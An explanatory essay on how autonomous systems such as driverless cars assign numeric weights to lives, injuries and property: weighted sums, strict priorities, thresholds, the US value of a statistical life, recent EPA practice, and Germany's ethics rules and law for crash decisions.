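# Assigning numeric values to people and objects for autonomous decisions

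## How a machine can hold a value for a person or a thing

An autonomous machine chooses among actions without asking a person each time. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, some weapons, and software that ranks patients for a scarce treatment. Many of these choices could hurt people or break things, and often every available action carries some risk. For example, a car that gives a cyclist more room moves closer to the oncoming lane. The machine therefore needs a rule for comparing one harm with another. That rule contains or implies numbers for how much a death counts compared with an injury, or an injury compared with a dented door.

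Public discussion tends to start from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander decides whether a runaway trolley kills five people or one. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) argues that this is the wrong place to start. The bystander chooses once and knows exactly what will happen, whereas a car has incomplete sensor data and makes a long series of choices, each of which changes the probabilities of later events. On her account, the moral trade-offs are in the objectives that engineers give the system, which affect its choices on every trip.

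The transport researcher Noah Goodall gives an everyday example in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (2016). A car is driving in the middle of three lanes, with a large truck on its right and a small car on its left. It edges left, away from the truck, which lowers the overall risk but puts more of it on the people in the small car. The software has traded one party's safety against another's, even though nobody has crashed.

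### Expected harm

The usual starting point is expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Where an action could turn out in several ways, the products add up:

expected harm of an action = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + …

Here each p is the probability of one outcome, and each h is the size of the harm in that outcome. An action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person has an expected harm of 0.001 deaths.

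Driving research uses this formula almost unchanged. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) multiplies the probability of a collision by an estimate of harm between 0 and 1. The estimate rises with the sudden change in speed from the crash, so the lighter party gets the higher number. The method then scores a planned path by its most dangerous moment. This is a value judgement of a sort, because a path that is risky for five seconds scores no worse than one that is equally risky for half a second.

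Both the probability and the severity of a harm are hard to estimate. Crashes are rare (the typical American driver has one every 257,000 kilometres, by Goodall's figure), so good probabilities for particular situations are scarce. Insurers know what a bumper costs, but the severity of injuries and deaths is much harder to quantify. A plain expected-harm formula also cannot add deaths to dollars, so the machine needs some way to relate them, whether a weighted sum, a strict priority, a threshold, or a set of implicit weights.

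### A weighted sum

A cost function is the formula a machine minimises when it chooses among actions. The simplest kind multiplies each expected harm by a weight, a number that says how much that consideration counts against the others, and adds up the results:

cost = (weight on deaths × expected deaths) + (weight on damage × expected damage) + (weight on delay × expected delay)

The ratio between two weights gives an exchange rate, such as how many dollars of damage the machine will accept to avoid one death. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) use a formula of this kind in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. They define risk as expected collision severity and multiply it by a weight that balances it against other costs, such as slow progress. In 683 simulated scenarios, counting everyone's risk instead of only the car's own lowered the risk cost for each other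 road user by 8% to 22% and raised the car's own by 7% to 9%.

Explicit weights are easy to inspect. CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard for driving software, and its *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* lists a coefficient for each kind of infraction: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for another vehicle, 0.60 for a static object, and 0.40 for running a red light. The score for a route is multiplied by 1 / (1 + the sum of the coefficients). Hitting one pedestrian cuts the score by half, while hitting two static objects, such as lampposts, cuts it further, to about 45% of what it would have been. CARLA presumably doesn't mean that two lampposts matter more than a person, but entrants compete on this score.

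Now take a case with dollars in it. A pedestrian steps into the road. If the car brakes in a straight line, there is a 2% chance that it kills the pedestrian. If it swerves, it does $40,000 of damage to parked cars and there is a 0.1% chance that it kills its own occupant. Let V be the weight on a death, in dollars:

- braking costs 0.02 × V
- swerving costs $40,000 + 0.001 × V

The weighted sums for braking and swerving are equal when 0.019 × V = $40,000, or when V is about $2.1 million. Braking is cheaper below that value, and swerving is cheaper above it. At $1 million a life, braking costs $20,000 and swerving costs $41,000. The US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of a statistical life was $11.6 million. This is roughly what many people together would pay for small risk reductions that prevent one expected death. At that value, braking costs $232,000 and swerving costs $51,600.

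The break-even point is sensitive to its assumptions. Halving the danger to the pedestrian, to 1%, more than doubles the break-even point, to $4.4 million. The calculation also assumes that the occupant and the pedestrian count equally. If the designer counts the occupant's life ten times as heavily, the car swerves only when the pedestrian's life is valued at more than $4 million, and at twenty times it never swerves. A cost function may therefore use more than one value for a life.

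### Strict priority

Many people find it repugnant to put a life and a row of parked cars into one sum. Strict priority avoids this by letting no amount of a lower good outweigh any amount of a higher one. Germany's rules for driverless cars rank human life above property in this way. In the braking case, the machine compares expected deaths first. It finds 0.02 if it doesn't swerve and 0.001 if it does, so it swerves without considering the damage. It would still swerve if the damage came to $40 million, whereas a machine using a weighted sum would swerve only if it counted a life as worth more than $2.1 billion.

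Engineers at the driverless-car company nuTonomy built a working system that uses ranked rules, described in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019). Each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it. One example rule measures the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies. The planner satisfies the higher rules as far as it can and uses lower rules only to break ties. Human safety ranks highest, with comfort and progress at the bottom. The production code had about 15 rules, and the engineers estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. Designers may still use weighted sums to combine rules of equal rank.

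The effect of a priority depends heavily on what it covers. Goodall imagines a car ordered to avoid pedestrians above all else. When someone appears in a two-lane tunnel, the car swerves into an oncoming bus full of passengers. This priority ranks one class of people above another, rather than lives above property.

Strict priority also takes a lot of computation, because at every decision, 10 to 100 times a second, an exact version must solve one optimisation problem per rank and then one more. Developers often approximate it with a single weighted sum whose weights are far apart, such as 100:10:1 for safety, law and comfort. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested this approximation in simulation at the truck-automation company Torc Robotics, in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*. They found that whether a weighted sum matches the strict ranking depends on the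 trade-offs available at that instant. No single set of weights stayed valid across the sampled moments of a drive, and a set typically worked for one sampling interval. The braking case shows why, since a V of $10 million gives the same result as strict priority when the damage is $40,000 but not when it is $40 million. A company can therefore announce a strict priority in good faith and ship a weighted sum that sometimes violates it.

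Giving a death infinite weight, so that it outranks any lesser harm, fails when the car has to compare risks. Infinity times any positive probability is still infinity, so if braking and swerving both carry some chance of a death, they come out equally bad and the car has no reason to prefer the safer one. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) sets out a better method, which scores deaths and lesser harms on separate scales and looks at the second only when the first is tied. This method gets the braking case right but still fails in everyday cases. In Smith's example, a short drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone. The drive scores slightly worse than staying at home on the first scale, so the method rules it out, no matter how many headaches it would relieve.

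A driverless car that gave avoiding deaths strict priority over every other benefit would never make a trip. Every trip carries a tiny chance of a death that staying parked does not, and no other benefit, however large, could outweigh it. An ambulance might still go out, because staying parked also puts lives at risk. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) also considers the opposite policy, in which the priority applies only when the harm is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so the priority would almost never apply.

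### Thresholds

The last way to hold a value is as a threshold, a fixed limit above which an action is forbidden or needs approval from someone more senior. Below the limit, other considerations count. In Goodall's example, a car can rarely establish with certainty that the far side of a double yellow line is clear. It may calculate a probability of 98%, or 99.99%. Engineers have to decide in advance how high that probability must be before the car crosses, and whether it should be lower when the obstacle ahead is a fallen pedestrian than when it is a plastic bag.

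In the braking case, if the limit is a 1% chance of killing anyone, braking is ruled out and the car swerves. At 5%, both actions are allowed, so the car brakes because braking is cheaper. At 0.05%, neither is allowed, and the car can't choose unless someone has supplied a second rule. People who dislike pricing lives may prefer a threshold to a weighted sum, but the choice between 1% and 5% still determines who bears the danger.

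Thresholds also have a logical problem. Huemer points out that two acts can each fall under the limit while the pair exceeds it. With a 1% limit, two manoeuvres at 0.9% each are allowed, although together they carry a 1.8% chance of a death. This may matter little for one driver, but a fleet that makes 100 million trips, each with a 1 in 100 million chance of a death, has an expected toll of one death, even though no single trip comes near the limit.

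*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) argues that strict priorities can still give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. As Smith describes it, the proposal is to leave out of the model any outcome whose probability is below a small threshold, which makes the pharmacy trip permissible. But the result then depends heavily on how the outcomes are divided up. Smith imagines a huge pile of identical painkillers, one of them poisoned. The chance of picking the poisoned pill can fall below the threshold, and the rule then allows someone to give a friend a pill from the pile. Worse, if each pill counts as a separate outcome, every outcome is below the threshold and the rule discards them all. Smith proposes defining negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome is instead of how improbable, but it is not obvious how an engineer would measure abnormality.

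### Weights nobody wrote down

Even if a designer writes no number for a life, the software's choices still weigh lives against other things. If the software brakes in its lane whenever something is in the way, then in the case above it makes the same choice as a weighted sum that values a life at less than $2.1 million. If the designer instead forgot to include property damage, damage has a weight of zero, and the car swerves into the parked cars for any positive value of life. Nobody wrote these implied weights, but an observer can work them out from the system's choices.

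Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this for published research. Their subject was reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, under a formula that its designers supply. A reward formula is a cost function with the sign reversed. They compared a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked, and looked for the success rate p at which the formula is indifferent between driving and staying put:

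reward for parking = p × reward for arriving + (1 − p) × reward for crashing

Suppose, using invented numbers, that parking earns 0, arriving earns +1 and crashing earns −9. Then p is 0.9, and a driver who crashes on one trip in ten scores the same as a parked car. If a trip is 10 kilometres, that is a crash about every 95 kilometres. To raise that distance to the typical American driver's 257,000 kilometres, the crash penalty would have to be about 25,700 times the reward for arriving.

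Knox and colleagues could run the calculation on nine of the published formulas, and seven scored the crash above staying parked. Even the most cautious of the nine would have allowed a crash rate 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where the comparison is unfair.) This was research code, and the results shouldn't be read as the opinions of the people who wrote it. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the formula by trial and error until the software drove acceptably.

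Lenient penalties have some merit, since a learner penalized too heavily for crashes may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves, but someone still has to know the proper value. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the collision penalty in the basic formula as "manually defined", and finds that existing safety standards don't define safety in a way that a designer could turn into a reward. Learning the weights from human driving doesn't obviously help either, because, as Knox and colleagues note, there is no apparent way to check the learned formula without already knowing the right one.

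Implied weights depend on the probabilities that the observer assumes and on the alternatives the machine had. A car that always brakes in its lane may do so because its makers wanted it to be predictable or didn't trust its estimates. If a machine brakes in one case and swerves in another in a way that no single weight could explain, it has no consistent exchange rate.

### The number, its author, and who answers for it

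Goodall opens with a courtroom scene set in 2034. A drunken man fell into the road, and a driverless car killed him when it could have swerved into an empty vehicle. His family's lawyer asks the lead software designer why the car didn't swerve, a question that combines three separate ones.

When a machine holds a value for a person or a thing, we can ask what the number is, who chose it, and who answers for the result. In the braking case, the number is a weight above or below $2.1 million, and an engineer with access to the software could find out which. Tolksdorf and colleagues say that the responsibility for balancing safety, efficiency and ethics currently falls mainly on the vehicle's designer. Censi and colleagues, who were designers, thought it shouldn't, and wanted national and global regulation to set the priorities on safety and liability after public debate. To establish who answers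 for the result, Roff would question the engineers who chose the objectives, since it makes no sense to hold a car to a moral duty.

The answers can differ. CARLA publishes every coefficient but gives little explanation beyond severity. A regulator might choose a weight that a manufacturer then has to defend in court. The designer on Goodall's witness stand may be able to state the number exactly without knowing where it came from, because a colleague raised it until the collisions stopped.

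## The dollar value of a statistical life in US regulation

The U.S. Department of Transportation publishes both the dollar value it uses for preventing a death and the method behind it. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the value of preventing one expected death, for analyses with a base year of 2025. Analysts compare that sum with the cost of a safety measure, such as a guardrail or a new braking standard.

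The name "value of a statistical life" (VSL) has misled many people, because the number doesn't price anyone's life. Trottenberg and Rivkin (2013), in *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, define it as the extra cost that people would bear for safety improvements that together reduce the expected number of deaths by one. (They were then the department's under secretary for policy and its general counsel.)

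Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year. On average one of them will die, and nobody knows which one. If each would pay $142 to remove the risk, then together they would pay:

100,000 × $142 = $14.2 million

Dividing one person's payment by the risk it removes gives the same answer, since $142 ÷ (1/100,000) is $14.2 million. Nobody in the group has agreed to die for that amount, and few could pay it to stay alive.

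### Where the $142 comes from

In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a death by the victim's lost earnings. This measure left out most of what families and friends care about, so economists turned to what people will pay for safety. They can infer it from real choices (revealed preference) or ask about imaginary ones (stated preference).

Most of the revealed-preference evidence comes from wages. Suppose two warehouse jobs are identical except that one carries an extra 1-in-20,000 risk of death each year and pays $500 more a year. Workers who take the riskier job accept $500 for that extra risk, which implies a VSL of $10 million. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so researchers need statistical methods to isolate the effect of danger on pay. They also have to assume that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are. Some of the better studies follow people who change jobs, so that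 the trade-off reflects one person's preferences.

Surveys can cover any risk and describe it accurately, but the answers are hypothetical, and the amounts people say they would pay often don't rise in proportion to the risk. If people say they would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk but only $200 to remove one twice as large, the first answer implies a VSL of $14.2 million and the second $10 million.

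The Office of the Secretary of Transportation has issued guidance on the value of a statistical life since 1993. Its 2008 edition drew on five studies, four of them syntheses of earlier research, and set the value at $5.8 million for 2007. For the 2013 edition, a panel of five economists unanimously advised the department to rely only on recent wage studies that used a complete federal census of workplace deaths. Officials found 15 such studies, kept nine, and took the average, $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. Most of the increase came from using different studies, since prices rose by only 28% over the decade to 2012 and real earnings barely changed.

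The average depends on which studies are included. The nine studies used had estimates ranging from $7.2 million to $12.8 million. Trottenberg and Rivkin excluded two others, at $21.7 million and $36.2 million, as implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average to about $12.7 million. The exclusions may well have been right, and one excluded study's author acknowledged that his estimates were very high. But judging a result implausible requires some prior idea of what the value of a statistical life should be.

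Since then the department has updated the figure every year for inflation and real income, without replacing the nine studies. The figure reached $9.6 million for 2015, $11.6 million for 2020 and $14.2 million for 2025. The nine studies reported their results in 1997 to 2003 dollars, so the current figure presumably reflects how American workers traded pay against danger about 25 years ago.

### Injuries as fractions of a death

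The department values an injury as a fraction of the VSL. The fractions in the 2013 guidance come from estimates of how much of a victim's remaining healthy life each kind of injury takes away. The dollar amounts below are those fractions multiplied by the 2025 VSL.

| Severity of injury | Fraction of a VSL | Value at $14.2 million | Injuries that equal one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | 333 |
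| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 | 21 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million | 9.5 |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million | 3.8 |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million | 1.7 |
| Unsurvivable | 1.000 | $14.2 million | 1 |

The last column expresses the value of preventing each injury as a fraction of the value of preventing a death, so an analyst who follows the guidance must value preventing 334 minor injuries slightly more than preventing one death. Trottenberg and Rivkin were cautious about these values. Reviewers had questioned the fractions' accuracy, and the department planned a further study. Because the values for deaths and injuries come partly from different methods, analysts must report the two separately as well as in total.

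### One figure for everyone

Richer people will pay more for safety, but estimates of how much more vary widely. Of the studies that Trottenberg and Rivkin cite, one found that a 1% rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by 0.5% to 0.6%, and another found 1.44%. The US Department of Transportation settled on 1%. Applying that rate to income differences between people would value preventing a death at $28.4 million for someone with twice the typical income and $7.1 million for someone with half. A road agency could then justify a safer crossing in a rich neighbourhood but not the same crossing in a poor one.

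The US Department of Transportation requires its analysts to use a single national value, regardless of the age or income of the people affected, how they travel or the nature of the risk. Researchers have published separate estimates for men and women, black and white workers, immigrants, and smokers, so the department could vary the figure. Trottenberg and Rivkin say it doesn't because transport rules usually affect a broad cross-section of people, and also for "policy reasons", which they don't explain.

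The value is the same for richer and poorer people in a given year, but it rises over time with expected income growth. The 2013 guidance raised it by 1.07% a year for expected growth in real wages, so a death prevented in 2042 counted as about $12.5 million in 2012 dollars, before discounting.

Using a single national figure can hurt poor people if they pay for the safety themselves. Suppose bus passengers would pay $70 to remove a risk, and a rule based on that figure adds $140 to their fares. They have to spend the money on safety when they would rather spend it on something else. If taxpayers generally cover the cost, this objection mostly disappears, and the single figure gives poor passengers more protection than they could afford.

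### The senior death discount

In 2002 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried varying the figure by age in its analysis of the Clear Skies Initiative, the George W. Bush administration's plan to cut pollution from power plants. Alongside its main estimate, it gave an alternative that valued preventing a death at $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million for people over 70. The 37% reduction came from British survey research of the 1980s, in which older people were willing to pay less for safety. The adjustment mattered a great deal because many of the people air pollution kills are old.

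Critics called the age adjustment the "senior death discount". Older people and environmental groups protested, some of them at the Environmental Protection Agency's public meetings on ageing and the environment. In May 2003 the agency's administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, announced that it would stop using the adjustment, and the White House budget office advised other agencies against it. Under the Department of Transportation's guidance, analysts also leave the VSL unchanged when a rule particularly affects infants, disabled passengers or elderly people, but they tell decision makers who the beneficiaries are.

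### The EPA stops putting a dollar value on cleaner air

In January 2026 the EPA left out the dollar value for two pollutants, fine particles (PM2.5) and ozone, in *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), a rule for new gas turbines of the kind that generate electricity. *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* (Reilly, 2026) reports that in 2024 the agency had proposed tighter limits for such turbines, with health benefits of up to $670 million. The final rule included no such figure.

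EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) argues that earlier analyses gave the public "a false sense of precision". It cites uncertainty about how many deaths a given concentration of pollution causes, how to value those deaths, and how to discount future benefits. It objects especially to the shortcut of applying one national average benefit to every ton of pollution, wherever it is emitted. The agency will therefore keep estimating emissions but will not convert the health effects into dollars until it is confident in its modelling. It also plans to study whether to treat exposure below the national air quality standards differently from exposure above them.

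These are real difficulties, but the agency treats uncertain costs differently in the same document. It lacked data on the cost of some controls, so it substituted the cost of another technology and noted that its figures for each affected turbine were probably too high. It still published a dollar range for industry's net savings, $33.8 million to $87 million at a 3% discount rate. In *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*, Hirji quotes Joseph Goffman, a former head of the agency's air office, who suggested giving a range for the health benefits too, as the agency had done before.

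The Stanford economist Marshall Burke said that agency officials "put zero value on human life" (Lubin, *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*). The agency had previously valued a statistical life at about $11.7 million. Its spokesperson, Brigit Hirsch, replied that "Dollars and cents don't define their worth", and its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said that it would still consider lives saved when setting limits. The agency also told The Daily Beast that the Biden administration had left many pollutants without a dollar value (*Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life*, 2026).

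Leaving a benefit blank has the same effect on a dollar total as entering zero. In KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), the environmental lawyer Richard Revesz warns that benefits are easier to ignore when only the costs have a dollar figure. But the total doesn't always decide the rule. A legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) notes that the Clean Air Act bases the turbine limits on the best available technology, taking its cost into account. It adds that a federal court held in 1973 that the agency need not weigh that cost against monetized health benefits. The 2024 proposal didn't make that comparison either. On this reading, the missing number changed what the public learned about the rule more than it changed the limits.

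Zeldin's promise to consider lives saved is easier to check than the charge that the agency values them at zero, since counting deaths doesn't require a VSL. In February 2026 the agency repealed its 2024 limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from coal and oil power plants. In its analysis, it listed heart attacks, strokes and lung cancer among the effects of particles but said it "did not quantify or monetize" them, according to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*. An opinion piece, Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026), describes the same omission in later rules on vehicles and wood products, and says the agency has extended it to other pollutants such as sulphur dioxide. Hirsch's reply defends omitting the dollar value of deaths but doesn't explain why the agency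 also omitted their number.

Putting the health benefits back would not always reverse the result. In 2024 the agency had estimated that the mercury limits would cost companies $860 million and bring $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits. The estimated costs exceeded the combined benefits, though these figures leave out anything the agency had not monetized.

The result is different for the greenhouse gas limits on power plants, which the agency repealed in September 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *EPA scraps power plant emissions limits in sweeping rollback*, 2026). Resources for the Future, which published *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, estimated in November that the health benefits lost through the repeal are worth more than double the agency's estimated cost savings. The institute's modelling has some of the uncertainties that the EPA complains of, but its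 estimate would have to be at least twice the true value for the savings to match the lost benefits.

The courts have not settled whether the agency may leave these benefits out. Health groups and a coalition of states challenged the mercury repeal in March 2026, but neither case had seen significant argument on the merits by late June, according to National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026). In June the same appeals court refused to strike down the 2024 national limit on fine particles, as Common Dreams' *'Good News for Clean Air' as Court Rejects Trump EPA Bid* reports, and opponents of the limit have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. That dispute concerns the agency's power to set the limit, not the value of a death.

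### When a machine uses the number

Economists built the VSL for comparing policies, where nobody knows whose death a rule will prevent. A driverless car's cameras, however, may show the specific people at risk. In the earlier braking case, braking carries a 2% risk of killing the pedestrian, while swerving carries a 0.1% risk of killing the occupant and causes $40,000 of damage. At $14.2 million a life, the expected cost is $284,000 for braking and $54,200 for swerving, so the car swerves.

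The case gives the same answer when treated as a policy for a town of 100,000 pedestrians where it happens ten times a year, to people nobody can identify in advance. If cars always brake, the expected toll is 0.2 deaths a year, or a risk of 2 in a million for each pedestrian. At the department's figure, each pedestrian would pay $28.40 a year to remove that risk, or $2.84 million in all. Swerving every time would cost $542,000 a year, counting the damage and the risk to occupants. Both totals are ten times those for the single case.

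The justification is weaker in a single case, however. People might pay $28.40 to avoid a risk of 2 in a million. The $284,000 comes from applying the same rate to a 2% risk, and most pedestrians could not pay it. Trottenberg and Rivkin warn against this because the VSL is no longer constant once the payment would take up a large part of someone's income. Asking what compensation the pedestrian would accept doesn't help much either, since many people would refuse any sum if the risk were high enough. A designer can avoid part of this problem by using the VSL to choose the software's general rule before anyone has stepped into the road.

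Even then, the VSL only measures what people would pay to reduce risks to themselves. A car that swerves moves risk from the pedestrian to the occupant, and wage studies and surveys about people's own safety don't show how much danger one person should be allowed to impose on another. Even if swerving gives the better total, the rule makes the town's pedestrians safer by putting car occupants at greater risk.

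If the car only has to choose between people, and everyone has the same VSL, its size doesn't affect the choice. Suppose the car can steer towards one person with a 2% chance of killing them, or towards another with a 1.5% chance. If V is the VSL, the expected costs are 0.02 × V and 0.015 × V, and the second is lower whether V is $14.2 million or $1. The size of V still doesn't matter when the car might injure people, because injury values are fractions of V, but the choice then depends on those fractions. A car using the department's fractions would accept up to a 10.5% chance of killing one person to avoid a certain serious injury to another. The dollar figure matters only when property, delay or some other cost is also at stake.

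Assigning different values to different people could change whom the car endangers. Suppose the person facing the 2% risk is 75, and the designer has applied the EPA's old 37% discount, which values that person's death at $8.9 million. Steering towards them then has an expected cost of $179,000, against $213,000 for the younger person at 1.5%. The car steers towards the older person, although this is more likely to kill someone. In 2002 the discount lowered a total in a benefits table, and no official used it to choose which person to endanger. Varying the VSL by income would have the same effect on anyone the car classified as poor.

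The department's safeguards also assume that a person makes the final decision. Trottenberg and Rivkin write that their values aren't a threshold separating justified from unjustified actions, and they require analysts to repeat each calculation with a low and a high VSL, $5.2 million and $12.9 million in 2012 dollars. Suppose that swerving would do $200,000 of damage instead of $40,000. The break-even VSL would be about $10.5 million, so a car using the 2012 figure of $9.1 million would brake, and one using the 2025 figure would swerve. An analyst could report both results and let an official choose, but the car has to act on one of them.

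## Germany's rules for crashes of driverless cars

German law requires driverless cars to put human life ahead of property, without assigning a numeric value to either. It also forbids them to favour one person over another because of age, gender or similar characteristics. Both requirements go back to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a panel of 14 experts that the federal transport minister set up in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The members included philosophers, engineers, an auxiliary bishop, the president of the German automobile club, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving Report* (2017) set out 20 rules. Rules 7, 8 and 9 cover crashes that a car can no longer avoid.

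### Rules 7, 8 and 9

Rule 7 gives human life top priority. As far as the technology allows, a car must be programmed to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to a person. The commission also placed highly developed animals above ordinary property, because they can suffer. If no person is at risk, a car should therefore hit a fence rather than a dog.

The commission's members knew that ranking people above property could sometimes lead to more injuries. Damage to property might mean an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid, and either could hurt people later. To minimise injuries, a car would have to estimate those later effects too. The commission adopted the rule anyway, because cars could follow it with existing technology and it offered the most safety in most cases.

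Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. The commission's example is a car that detects children playing ahead on a hillside road. A human driver would choose between going over the cliff and risking killing the children. In a driverless car, a programmer has made that choice in advance, without seeing the road. The commission disliked this even where the programmer's choice was ethically correct, because people would no longer decide about their own deaths and the state might start prescribing the right choice. It therefore concluded in Rule 8 that nobody can clearly standardise such decisions, or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question.

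The commission also relied on the distinction in German criminal law between unlawful and culpable acts. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may still find that he isn't culpable. In 1951 the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car away from a passenger train and kills three workers on a siding. Welzel argued that he was not culpable. Courts make such judgments afterwards, about one person who had seconds to act. An engineer who has months to decide, and whose decision applies to every car sold, has a much weaker claim to that excuse.

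Even without a standard answer, the software in the car on the hillside determines whether it stays on the road.

Rule 9 bans any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, so a German car could not use anything like the EPA's old discount for people over 70. The rule also prohibits "offsetting" victims, which means trading one person's life against the lives of others, but says general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't.

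### The dispute over saving the greater number

The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries are hard to reconcile when a car can't stop. Suppose five people are ahead of it, one is to the side, and whoever it hits will die. To reduce the number of deaths, the car would have to steer into the one person.

The Ethics Commission offered an argument for allowing this. When a car is programmed, nobody knows who the victims will be. Suppose six people use the road and each is equally likely to be in any of the six positions. Each has a 5 in 6 chance of dying if the car goes straight and a 1 in 6 chance if it swerves. Before they knew their positions, all six would have reason to prefer the car that swerves, including the one it will kill. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but will harm a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

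The argument applies only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally, which may not happen in real traffic. Suppose that ten times a year in some town, a driverless car has to hit either a lone cyclist or a car carrying three people, and everyone in its path dies. If the software chose at random, an average of 5 cyclists and 15 car occupants would die. If it always saved the greater number, 10 cyclists and no occupants would die. Total deaths would fall from 20 to 10, but cyclist deaths would double, so cyclists could reasonably say that the rule was never in their interest.

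In any case, the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It classed any killing by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong, and held that nobody has a duty to die for others, even if that is the only way to save them. (A wrong need not make the manufacturer liable. The commission's comparison was with an airbag that kills someone by inflating improperly, where the maker isn't liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise the risk.)

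The commission allowed a possible exception for cases where several lives are already in imminent danger and all that matters is saving as many innocent people as possible. In such cases, it seemed reasonable to choose the course that would kill the fewest people, but the members could not reach a consensus on this and asked for in-depth studies.

The exception covers a choice between five people and one only if the one was already in danger. If the car was heading for the five, steering away from them endangers someone who was safe. If the car is skidding and could hit either the five or the one, all six are already in danger. This distinction makes some sense for a human driver, who has a course and departs from it, but it is much harder to apply to software that constantly replans its path and may have no default course.

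### The hijacked aircraft

The commission's ban on offsetting follows a case about hijacked planes. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) struck down a law that let the defence minister order the armed forces to shoot down a plane if someone meant to use it as a weapon against people. The judges relied on the right to life and on human dignity, which Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, protects. They reasoned that if the state kills the helpless passengers and crew to save people on the ground, it treats them as objects and uses their deaths as a means of rescue.

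The court rejected several arguments for the law. It called the idea that people consent to being shot down when they board a plane "an entirely preposterous fiction". It also gave no weight to the claim that the passengers were doomed anyway, because a life has the same protection however long it will last. On that reasoning, a car could hardly favour a child because she has more years left. The state could not rely on its duty to protect the people on the ground either, since it may fulfil that duty only by constitutional means. Shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board would not have violated human dignity, but the court struck down the whole provision because the federal parliament had lacked the power to pass it. The court did not decide whether a minister who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime.

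The Ethics Commission thought that lawmakers should respect this judgment, although constitutional lawyers and ethicists dispute it. The Commission treated the programming of cars as a different case because nobody knows the victims yet. But nobody knew the victims of the aircraft law when parliament passed it either, because it was a general rule and almost any citizen might one day have been on the plane or underneath it. The court looked at what the law would do to the people on board when the order came. A rule for cars must therefore differ in some other way to escape the same objection.

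The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair suggests two differences between a driverless car's crash and the case of a hijacked plane heading for a stadium. First, road users all face a similar risk, so they form a kind of community that could accept a rule in advance, whereas the plane's passengers and the crowd in the stadium do not. Second, a car's manoeuvre seldom means certain death, because the software compares probabilities of a collision and the person it steers towards may well survive.

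The argument that everyone shares the risk fails where the risks differ, as they do for the cyclists. The argument about probability is stronger, since traffic law already allows people to impose small risks on each other, but it weakens as the danger to the one person approaches certainty. In the aircraft case, however, the Federal Constitutional Court counted uncertainty against shooting the plane down, because officials would be acting largely on suspicion and someone might still save the passengers. By the same reasoning, doubt about whether the five people ahead would die should make a designer more reluctant to endanger the one.

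### Section 1e and the 2022 decree

Parliament turned part of the commission's work into law in July 2021, in what Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, describe as the first comprehensive national law on autonomous driving. It added Section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, which allows a car to drive itself within an approved area. The car must have an accident-avoidance system that:

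- aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- takes account of the importance of different legal interests, such as life and property, when harm to one or another is unavoidable, and gives the protection of human life the highest priority;
- does not weight people further by personal characteristics when danger to one life or another is unavoidable.

Parliament left out Rule 9's ban on offsetting victims. It also set a narrower priority than Rule 7, which puts any injury to a person ahead of damage to property. Section 1e gives the highest priority only to life, so a car that must either break someone's leg or wreck a van need only take account of how important each is.

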